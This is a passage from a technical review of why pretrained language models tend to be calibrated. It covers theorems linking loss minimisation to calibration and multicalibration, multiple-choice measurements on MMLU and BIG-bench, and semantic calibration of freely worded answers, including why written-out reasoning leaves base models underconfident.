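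One version of this argument can be proved. It assumes that a procedure can find the best model of any given size and that computing a correction adds a fixed amount to the size. The search starts with a small model and compares it with the best model that is larger by that amount. If the larger model improves the expected squared loss by no more than $\alpha$, the search keeps the smaller one. Otherwise it moves to the larger model and repeats the comparison. The loss starts at 1 or less and falls by more than $\alpha$ with each enlargement, so the search ends within $1/\alpha$ steps, and the final model has a gap of at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 100 enlargements and the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. However, no known procedure is guaranteed to find the best neural network of a given size.

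Another proof concerns regularised training, which minimises the loss plus a penalty $\lambda\mu(f)$ for the complexity $\mu(f)$ of the model $f$. It assumes that every smooth correction of a model in the family is also in the family, and that a correction raises the complexity by at most 1. If a correction lowered the expected squared loss of the best model by more than $\lambda$, the corrected model would have a lower penalised loss than the best one, which is impossible. Smooth corrections can therefore lower the expected loss by at most $\lambda$, so the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Logistic regression fails the first assumption, since its logits have to be linear in the inputs.

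Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, point out that this proof assumes the loss is minimised over the whole population, which is impossible in practice, and uses an abstract penalty that doesn't correspond to standard training. They prove a version for a finite training set and a standard penalty on the squared norm of the predictor. On the training data, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}}$, where err is the gap between the penalised loss that training reached and the best achievable one. For new data, the bound has additional terms that shrink as the training set grows.

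They then checked whether the assumption about corrections holds for kernel methods, an older family of models that predict by comparing a new case with the training cases. It holds for one common kernel when the input is a single number. It fails for the same kernel with several inputs and for the widely used Gaussian kernel, though they could still prove a weaker guarantee. Even when the assumption holds, the bound is loose, because one of its terms exceeds 0.12 with 10,000 training examples. These results give the link between regularisation and calibration more support, but they don't cover deep networks.

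For deep networks, the argument depends on stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Some theorists believe that this method behaves as if it were penalising complexity. If so, and if adding a correction to the network raises the hidden penalty only slightly, the proof about regularised training would apply. Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture that gradient descent can easily change a deep network's parameters to add a smooth correction, so training would normally have made any such change that lowers the loss before it ended. They call this "informal and speculative". They have no complete proof that training a deep network on natural data produces calibration, partly because such a proof would need precise definitions of the architecture, the training procedure and "natural data".

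### Calibration within many groups

Suppose a model is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another, and the errors cancel at each level of confidence. A post-processing rule that depends only on the prediction can't fix these errors. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that rules them out by requiring calibration within many groups of cases at once. Researchers introduced it as a standard of fairness towards groups of people.

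The definition uses auditors. An auditor $c$ is a function of the input $x$ and the prediction $f(x)$, with values between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated to within $\gamma$ if, for every auditor in a chosen class,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

An auditor might equal 1 for medical questions that the model answers with a confidence of about 0.8, and 0 for everything else. The condition then limits the model's average error on those questions. The limit is looser for small groups because the condition averages over all cases. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the average error within a group that makes up a tenth of all cases can be as large as 0.1, and the condition guarantees nothing for a group that makes up a hundredth.

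In a companion paper from the same year, Błasiok and colleagues proved that minimising the loss over neural networks produces multicalibration for nearly every network size. The result covers any network with $n$ nodes whose expected squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at that size. For any $\alpha > 0$, and for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, every such network is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$ with respect to all networks with $k$ nodes.

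The proof again turns a calibration error into a way to lower the loss. If some auditor has an average of $\beta$ in the definition, then adding $\beta$ times the auditor to the model's output lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. The combined network has $n + k + 2$ nodes: the original $n$, the auditor's $k$, and two that keep the output between 0 and 1. So $\beta$ can be large only if the best network of size $n+k+2$ is much better than the best one of size $n$. The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can drop by more than $\alpha$ between sizes $n$ and $n+k+2$ for only a limited number of values of $n$, which are the exceptions.

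With auditors of 100 nodes and $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes, and at every other size the best network is multicalibrated to within 0.1. Tightening the 0.1 to 0.01 raises the maximum number of exceptions to 1,020,000. Even then, a size picked at random from a range of a billion is very unlikely to be an exception. Adding a small penalty per node to the loss removes the exceptions, and a similar theorem holds for cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues doubt that their method of proof could give a much lower limit for squared loss, because they found a case with this order of exceptions in a simpler family of models. The models in that family are functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

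The theorem gives some reason to hope that language models with low loss are calibrated on particular subjects as well as on average. But it applies only when the loss is near the lowest possible for a network of that size, and Błasiok and colleagues call their assumption of unlimited data and computing power "highly unrealistic". It also covers only groups that a small network can identify from the input. They knew of no experiments measuring multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets, and they warned against concluding that minimising loss produces fairness without further effort.

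### Training loss and test loss

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data, but calibration on new cases depends on whether correcting the model's probabilities would lower the loss on those cases. The difference between the training loss and the loss on new cases may explain why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split a network's ECE on new data into its ECE on the training data and the difference between the two. In their main experiment they trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, using images from a synthetic set of five million. One version went through the same 10,000 images 100 times. During the first 1,000 batches its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and new images, though it still got more than 20% of the new images wrong. Then it began to fit the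 training images almost perfectly and to give most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. By the end, its error rate and ECE on the training images were approaching zero, while its ECE on new images was close to its error rate on them.

We would expect that last result from a network that has memorised its training set, because log loss then pushes its confidence towards 1. If the network is almost certain of every answer and wrong on 8% of new cases, its ECE is about 8%.

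The other version never trained on the same image twice, and its ECE on new images stayed at about 0.05 or below. Carrell and colleagues also tested several other architectures on small training sets. Throughout training, the gap between test and training ECE was no larger than the gap between test and training error. They present this as an empirical pattern and say it doesn't always hold.

The low ECE on training data is the best evidence here for the conjecture about gradient descent. It was close to zero in nearly all the networks in the study, including ones that still made many mistakes on their training images. Gradient descent seems to find the simple corrections, at least for the training data. If so, a correction such as temperature scaling can help on new data only to the extent that the network's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on the training data. That difference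 was evidently large for the 110-layer ResNet of 2017, where temperature scaling removed most of the ECE.

Pretraining a language model is more like the version with fresh images. Błasiok and colleagues noted in 2023 that most modern language models were trained with only one pass over their text. Each batch is then new to the model, so lowering the loss on it amounts to lowering the expected loss on text of the same kind. Passages that appear many times in the corpus are an exception, since the model can memorise them. Making several passes over a smaller corpus also brings training closer to that of the early image classifiers.

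This account suggests that more pretraining data improves the calibration of image classifiers, but in the 2021 survey it didn't do so consistently. The account explains the contrast between memorising a small dataset and making one pass over a huge one fairly well, but it probably doesn't explain the smaller differences among networks that all generalise well.

### Binary labels and a single distribution

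The 2023 theorem on the post-processing gap covers yes-or-no outcomes, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalence for many classes and for whole answers grouped by meaning.

The restriction to one distribution matters more in practice. The gap and the calibration error are both averages over the same population, which for a base model is its training text. Suppose trivia questions make up 1% of that text, and the model always answers them with a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time. Correcting its confidence to 0.6 would lower the squared loss on trivia by 0.04, but the average loss over all the text by only 0.0004. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to make the correction, although a test consisting only of trivia would show an ECE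 of 20%. Multicalibration would limit such errors for groups that are large enough and easy enough to recognise, but again only within the training distribution.

If the test questions come from a different distribution, the theorem gives no guarantee. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their argument needs local loss optimality on each set of test questions separately. They assume this holds, which they consider plausible when the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data.

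## Measurements on multiple-choice and true/false questions

The theory does not guarantee that base models are calibrated on a set of exam questions, so researchers have to test this. Many have used questions with a fixed list of answers, because the model's confidence is easy to measure and a program can mark its answers.

Much of the later work builds on Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They also used MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

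### Letters as answers

Kadavath and colleagues used the lettered format described earlier. For their calibration charts, they pooled the probabilities of all the options and sorted them into ten bins of equal count. For the ECE, they used only the option the model rated most probable for each question, as most studies do.

Using only the top option makes the ECE larger than using all the options. Suppose a model always gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is right 60% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy for the top option is 0.1. If the other three share the remaining 40% equally, each is right 13.3% of the time, a gap of 0.033. The average gap over all four options is 0.05.

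In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on all five sets of questions, including LogiQA, which is hard for language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good with no examples in the prompt and better with five. Kadavath and colleagues show the ECE in charts without printed values, so later studies are a better source of numbers.

The examples were drawn at random from the test itself. For BIG-bench they came from the same task as the question, and for MMLU they could come from any subject. Users rarely have solved questions of the same kind to put before their own, so the results without examples are closer to ordinary use.

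Across the BIG-bench tasks, a model's accuracy had no noticeable correlation with its calibration.

The lettered format shows the model its options in advance and makes each answer a single token. BIG-bench's default format lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with the default format.

Longer answers can distort the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the first tokens of two options 0.5 each. The first option is only one token long, but the second has four more tokens, and the model gives each of them 0.9 because the answer could continue in other ways. The second option therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33. After rescaling to sum to 1, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the difference comes entirely from wording.

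Letters probably also help by bringing predicting the text closer to predicting the truth. When a training document includes a lettered question and its answer, the answer is usually correct, since people try to write accurate answer keys. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between the truth and what humans say.

### "None of the above" and the extremes

A model can choose among listed options just by comparing them. To test whether it could also judge each option independently, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above". This makes some questions ambiguous or impossible, but they considered the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

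With "none of the above" as one of the four options, accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, "none of the above" is right about a quarter of the time, but even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Neither five nor twenty examples in the prompt fixed this, which is surprising because twenty should be enough to show that the option is often right.

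One possible explanation is that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in exams people write, so the model's low probability for it may have matched how often it was correct in the training text. Another is that the option requires a different skill, because choosing it means rejecting every name on the list. Someone who thinks George Washington is a better answer than Michael Jackson can pick Washington without being sure he is correct. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

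The models did better when asked about one answer at a time. For each BIG-bench question, Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked separately whether each was (A) True or (B) False. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident at the extremes. Answers to which it assigned a probability near 1 of being true were false too often, and answers to which it assigned a probability near 0 were true too often.

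Miscalibration at very high or low confidence has little effect on ECE. If a tenth of the predictions have an average confidence of 0.98 and are right 93% of the time, they add 0.005 to it. But a developer who wants an error rate of at most 2% would rely on those predictions and get an error rate of 7%. The test may also have been fairly easy, since a wrong option picked at random is often less plausible than the most plausible wrong option.

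### What "pretrained" meant in earlier studies

Some earlier and contemporary results look inconsistent with these, partly because researchers used the word "pretrained" for different things. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models of about 110 million parameters that learn by filling in words hidden from a text. They first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, and only then measured the probabilities the resulting classifier gave to its labels.

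The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and choosing the likeliest of four continuations of a description. The ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027 on new examples from the dataset a model was trained on, and between 0.036 and 0.126 on a different dataset for the same task. RoBERTa chose the right continuation 82% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, with an ECE of 0.018, and 42% of the time on a harder set designed to mislead such models, with an ECE of 0.119.

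Pretraining helped most on unfamiliar data. A much smaller model without pretraining had an ECE of 0.404 on the harder set of continuations, but its ECE on one of the familiar datasets was 0.010, lower than that of either pretrained model. Desai and Durrett also tried temperature scaling. Fitted on the familiar data, it brought RoBERTa's ECE on that data below 0.01 for all three tasks, but it only reduced the ECE on the harder set from 0.119 to 0.112.

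There was less evidence for models that hadn't been fine-tuned. In 2021 DeepMind briefly studied the calibration of its language model Gopher on MMLU. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that the promising results led them to try a variety of multiple-choice formats. The BIG-bench collaboration reported in 2022 that calibration improved with model size.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) concluded the opposite in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, writing that such models "don't learn to become calibrated in training". They also studied fine-tuned classifiers, built from the pretrained models RoBERTa and T5. The classifiers judged the sentiment of reviews, decided whether one sentence follows from another, and sorted news stories and questions by topic. The researchers varied the number of examples, the length of training, the number of adjustable parameters and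 the model size, and measured ECE with 100 equally filled bins.

They describe two phases. In the first, accuracy and confidence rise at different speeds, and the ECE fluctuates. In the second, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, which raises the ECE. On sentence inference, T5's accuracy was 86.5% and its average confidence 94.9%, for an ECE of about 0.08. On a harder set of inference questions, its accuracy was 31% and its average confidence 86%.

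Chen and colleagues give two reasons why their results conflict with those from BIG-bench. First, accuracy on BIG-bench was still far from its ceiling, so larger models were in the first phase, where accuracy can rise as fast as confidence. Second, earlier work did not measure confidence in wrong answers, which consistently rose with model size and with pretraining.

The first explanation is plausible, but the second is weaker, because a rise in confidence in wrong answers is not evidence of miscalibration unless confidence also exceeds accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in its wrong answers is 0.9. A similar model with 0.95 confidence and 95% accuracy would be more confident in its wrong answers and just as well calibrated. Confidence in wrong answers is related to discrimination,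 which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The rising ECE is evidence of what happens when a network trains for a long time on a limited set of labelled examples. The small Vision Transformer that went through the same 10,000 images 100 times behaved similarly. Pretraining differs because most of the text is new to the model. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) supports this distinction. It found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at its original task of filling in hidden words, and argued that ordinary fine-tuning loses features worth keeping.

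### Calibration in the course of pretraining

A direct test requires models that have only been pretrained, ideally with copies saved during training. Pythia, a family of open research models, provides both. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They also tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter model through its training.

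Zhu and colleagues gave the models three kinds of task, the simplest of which was to predict a token at a random position in text from the same collection as the training data. The ECE was below 0.1 for models of every size, and size made little difference. They call this well calibrated, though 0.1 is a generous limit, equal to the ECE of the overconfident model in the twenty-answer example. The ECE fell early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model didn't have to be good at predicting text to have fairly reliable probabilities.

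In another task, the model had to produce the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated here, and size had a stronger effect.

The third task was MMLU, with five examples in the prompt. Pythia models of every size scored only slightly above chance, which is 25% with four options. But as size increased, their ECE fell steadily and their confidence settled into a lower and narrower range. ECE also fell over most of the training run, again with almost no gain in accuracy, but rose at the final checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the rise but had no later checkpoints to test this.

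The MMLU result doesn't show that the larger Pythia models could tell which of their answers were right. A model that knows nothing can be perfectly calibrated on four-option questions by giving each option a probability of 0.25. The larger models had learned not to be confident without grounds, which is useful, and Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may be more aware of what they can do.

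The trend with size held in most of the other model families they tested. The ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is also instruction-tuned), but some of the original LLaMA models were exceptions.

### Figures for recent base models

Two 2026 studies give calibration figures for newer open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six base models on MMLU in the lettered format and measured calibration with ten bins of equal width. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three on translated questions from GlobalMMLU, which has four options per question and covers 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options and covers 29. They computed confidence from the perplexity of each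 candidate answer (a measure of how improbable its tokens are on average), rescaled into probabilities over the options.

| Base model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | MMLU | 62.8% | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | MMLU | 74.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen3, 4B | MMLU | 67.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, 30B | MMLU | 81.4% | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | MMLU | 49.5% | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | MMLU | 73.0% | 0.103 |
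| Gemma 2, 2B | GlobalMMLU | 32.6% | 0.051 |
| Mistral, 7B | GlobalMMLU | 35.4% | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GlobalMMLU | 43.1% | 0.023 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | MMLU-ProX | 13.7% | 0.040 |
| Mistral, 7B | MMLU-ProX | 23.8% | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | MMLU-ProX | 19.2% | 0.143 |

The six low ECEs on MMLU come from all four options of each question. The ECE for the top answer alone could be about twice as large, as the earlier example shows. The sample also seems small. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With that many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance.

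The improvement with size is much less clear here than it was in 2022. In the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model's ECE is lower by less than 0.01, which is well within the noise. In the Gemma family, it is higher by 0.04, which is probably not due to chance. Size may matter less once even the small models are competent at the format.

Two of the three models were much worse calibrated on the ten-option questions than on the four-option ones. The third, Gemma 2, kept a low ECE, with an accuracy not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The ten-option questions are also harder and cover different languages, so the number of options may not be the cause of the difference.

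Llama's ECE of 0.143 may understate its miscalibration. Huang and colleagues also report an average entropy of 0.391 for this model on MMLU-ProX. If this is the entropy of its probabilities over the options, the model must have given its top answer at least two thirds of the probability on average, but it was right 19% of the time. An ECE computed over all ten options could still be near 0.14, because most options would have small probabilities and add little to the error.

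Even so, researchers now generally treat base models as the better-calibrated reference for post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models as "reasonably well calibrated" on multiple-choice tasks, and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses their confidence to correct that of post-trained models. The MMLU figures support that description, though not a stronger one, and the MMLU-ProX figures are a reason not to extend it to every multiple-choice test.

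### Public questions, pooled subjects and short lists

MMLU was public before any of the models in the table were trained, so some of its questions and answers may have been in their training data. Memorised questions raise accuracy and can hide overconfidence. Suppose half of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.9 are to memorised questions, and all of these are right. The other half are to unfamiliar questions, and only 80% of these are right. Overall, 90% of the answers are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated at that confidence. On questions written after its training, it would be overconfident by 10 points.

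Memorisation doesn't explain why the larger Pythia models had a lower ECE on MMLU, because they scored near chance, and a model that had learned the answers would have scored higher. Memorisation is a more serious possibility for a model with an accuracy of 81%.

Pooling questions can also hide miscalibration. A chart for all of MMLU combines 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, so overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another. Averages over dozens of languages can hide differences between them in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues plotted the ECE of each BIG-bench task separately, which avoids cancellation between tasks, but most studies report a single number.

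Measuring calibration separately for each subject takes many questions. The full MMLU test has about 14,000, or roughly 250 per subject. With ten equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.06 on 250 questions by chance alone, which is as large as most of the MMLU values in the table. Five questions per subject are far too few to measure calibration on any one subject.

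Choosing from a short list of options is also easier than answering unaided, because a model can find the right answer by ruling out the others. With four options, its confidence in the top one can never be below 0.25. But its best guess at an obscure question asked without options may have a 2% chance of being right. A model could pass all these tests without ever giving its best answer a confidence that low.

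## Tests on freely worded answers

A model that answers in its own words spreads its probability over many phrasings. Suppose it responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 40% of the time and "It's Paris" 30% of the time. Its confidence that the answer is Paris is the sum, 70%, if it has no other way of saying so. In practice, there are too many phrasings to list them all and add up their probabilities.

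Researchers can estimate the total by sampling, as described earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple did this for base models in November 2025 and proposed an explanation of why these models might be calibrated about meanings when they are trained only to predict tokens. A workshop paper from the same year, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, uses essentially the same measure of confidence.

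### Confidence from fifty samples

For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They group the responses by meaning, take the largest group as the model's answer, and call that group's share of the responses the semantic confidence.

Suppose a model gives 50 sampled answers to the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" It answers "George Eliot" 21 times, "It was George Eliot" 9 times and "Mary Ann Evans, who wrote as George Eliot" 5 times. It also names Jane Austen 9 times, Charlotte Brontë 4 times and Elizabeth Gaskell twice. The largest group has 35 of the 50 samples, so the semantic confidence in George Eliot is 0.7, though the most common wording has a share of only 0.42. A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right for 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, and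 likewise for other values.

The share is only an estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 for 50 samples if the true probability is 0.7. It also tends to be too high, because it is partly by luck that the largest group is so large. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyse this as a case of the winner's curse. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the larger group will have 56% of the 50 samples on average. The problem is worse when the model is very uncertain. If it picked someone's birthday at random from the 365 days of the year, at least two of the 50 samples would match 97% of the time, giving a confidence of at least 0.04 even though each day has a probability of about 0.003.

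As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. On average this gives the true probability of the chosen answer, which may be lower than that of the model's most probable answer if the first batch led to a different choice. They prove that the single-batch and held-out estimates both approach the right value as the number of samples grows, and that the held-out estimate has a smaller calibration error on questions where the top two answers are close. Nakkiran and colleagues used the same 50 samples to choose the answer and measure its share, so their confidences are probably a little too high, mostly on questions where the answers vary widely.

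### Calibration with respect to a grouping

The theory begins with a function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a response $z$ and returns the group that the response belongs to. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses in group $k$ gives the model's probability for the group:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the group with the highest probability and $y$ the reference answer. The model has confidence calibration with respect to $B$, or B-calibration for short, if

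$$\Pr\bigl(B(x,y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Grouping responses by meaning gives semantic calibration, and grouping them by option letter gives multiple-choice calibration. The definition also allows stranger groupings, such as by first letter, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping but not another.

The theorem about yes-or-no outcomes compared a model with versions in which a rule had changed a single probability. The corresponding rule for a language model multiplies the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $\tau$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the group's confidence $c$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly B-calibrated if and only if no such reweighting lowers its expected cross-entropy over whole responses.

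To see why, take all the questions where the largest group has confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the fraction of them where that group is right. Reweighting changes the expected loss on these questions by

$$\log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau.$$

The first term comes from the rescaling. The second comes from the change in the probability of the reference answer, which the rule multiplies by $e^{\tau}$ when the answer is in the largest group. At $\tau = 0$ the expression is zero and its slope is $c - a$. The expression is convex in $\tau$, so its minimum is at $\tau = 0$ exactly when $c = a$, that is, when confidence equals accuracy.

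Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. The best correction is $\tau = -0.44$, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023 nats per response. For a ten-token response, that is a reduction of about 0.002 nats per token, so the incentive to make this correction in training is small.

In an approximate version of the theorem, a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. Neither version explains why training would produce such a model. That depends on whether a base model can learn the reweighting.

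### Correcting whole answers one token at a time

A language model produces one token at a time, so it can make whole answers about Paris less likely only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. For each candidate token, let $g$ be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if it continues with that token. Multiplying each candidate's probability by $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$ and rescaling at every position has exactly the same effect as reweighting whole responses.

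Suppose the model from the start of this section has two other responses: "It's Rome", with a probability of 0.1, and "Rome", with 0.2. Its confidence in Paris is 0.7, and the correction should bring it down to 0.6. The table shows the adjustment to the first token.

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
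| "It" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.732 | 0.390 |
| "Rome" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.267 |

When the response begins "It's", the same rule lowers the probability of "Paris" as the next word from 0.75 to about 0.66. The total probability of the Paris answers is then 0.343 + 0.390 × 0.66, or 0.6.

The size of the correction in the table depends on the model's confidence of 0.7, and the multipliers depend on where each opening is likely to lead. That confidence and those likely outcomes must both be available before the model has produced anything. Theorem 10 in the same paper shows that, given this information, a small circuit on top of the original network can compute the corrected probabilities. This requires only the distribution of answers the model would give if it were asked the question many times, not the right answer.

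Of the three steps in the full argument, only the equivalence between B-calibration and local loss optimality has a complete proof. Another step is the assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unmade. Nakkiran and colleagues take this assumption from Błasiok and colleagues, whose theorem about networks of nearly every size supports a related but weaker claim. The remaining step is that a model can easily learn the reweighting if it can predict its own spread of answers. Theorem 10 proves only that a slightly larger network could represent the corrected model, and gradient descent might not find it.

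Models are pretrained on more than trivia, so the argument also has to cover several sets of questions at once. Calibration on each of two sets is equivalent to local loss optimality for a larger family of corrections, which may also depend on the set a question comes from. The model must therefore be able to tell the sets apart, which is easy when one contains trivia questions and the other word problems.

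The argument does not extend to the full distribution over groups. Corrections to that distribution could depend on the probabilities of all the groups together, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider that set of corrections too large for a model to learn from its training data. A model might therefore assign a reliable probability to its most probable answer but unreliable probabilities to the others.

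### Over 650 evaluations

The theory predicts semantic calibration for base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this, along with cases the theory doesn't cover, in more than 650 evaluations. The models, nearly thirty of them base models, had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama 3 families. (The paper's main text names Gemini, but its list of models has Gemma instead.)

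Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test knowledge. SimpleQA's makers chose questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. The other two datasets test mathematics. GSM8K has primary-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition-style problems. The researchers used 10,000 questions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer.

Every prompt began with five solved examples, with answers in one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a complete sentence, or written-out reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers varied the structure of the complete sentences to encourage different wordings of the same answer. They used the reasoning style only for mathematics.

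For most mathematical answers, a program could extract the final number or formula and compare it with the others. For trivia answers in full sentences, a post-trained 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 extracted a short answer from each response. The same model judged whether two trivia answers agreed, so the groups depend partly on its judgements, such as whether "the 1920s" and "1925" are the same answer.

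The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, which replaces the bins of the ECE with a weighted average over nearby confidences. SmoothECE differs from the similarly named smooth calibration error in the theorems of Błasiok and colleagues. With the settings used here, its values are roughly comparable to those of an ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

On all four datasets, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The table gives the SmoothECE of three of these models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

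| Base model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

The calibration errors for direct answers are lower than any of the MMLU figures for base models in the previous section, though the questions and the measure differ. These low errors don't imply that the models were good at the problems. A model that can't solve a competition problem without working it out is likely to give many different direct answers, and its low confidence then matches its low accuracy. Confidence in a freely worded answer can also fall below 0.25, the minimum for the top choice among four options, which makes this a harder test of calibration at low confidence.

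The similarity between direct phrases and full sentences is some evidence for the theory. A sentence can begin in many ways that don't reveal the answer, so a model calibrated only for its next token could easily have unreliable probabilities for the meaning of the whole sentence.

Image classifiers vary much more in calibration than these base models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss starts to rise. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues followed was trained past that point.

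### No improvement with size

Among base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated. These results fit the theory, which requires only that a model can predict its own answers, and a weak model may do that as well as a strong one.

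In the multiple-choice studies, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with size. Those studies measured confidence as the probability of a letter, while the test on freely worded answers measured it as the share of answers with a given meaning. A small model may also have trouble connecting each option with its letter, which it doesn't have to do when it writes out an answer after five examples.

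The age of the models is another possible reason. The older studies tested models from 2023 or before, and the newer base models in the MMLU table showed little or no improvement with size either. Testing both formats on the same models, old and new, would help separate these explanations.

### Why written-out reasoning breaks calibration

The same base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering, as the last column of the table shows. The subject matter can't be the cause, because the problems were the same. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model can't predict how its final answers to a hard problem would be distributed until it has worked through the steps, so at the first token it can't make the correction that calibration requires. Reasoning is useful because it produces answers that the model couldn't have given immediately, and the argument for calibration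 doesn't apply to such answers.

These models were consistently underconfident, which is surprising because models are more often overconfident. On GSM8K the most common answer was nearly always right, even though it had only a weak plurality.

For example, suppose that a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. About 60% of its samples will reach the right answer. The other 40% go wrong at different points and end with many different numbers, so the right answer is easily the most common. If the same is true of every problem, the semantic confidence is about 0.6, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. This underconfidence concerns the most common answer among the 50 samples. A single response from this model will be right only about 60% of the time.

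The example also suggests another explanation. Small errors in a model's token probabilities add up over a long response, and reasoning makes responses much longer, which could scatter the answers whether or not the model could have predicted them. Both explanations could be true, and comparing direct answers with reasoning doesn't separate them, because reasoning changes both the length of the response and the predictability of the answer.

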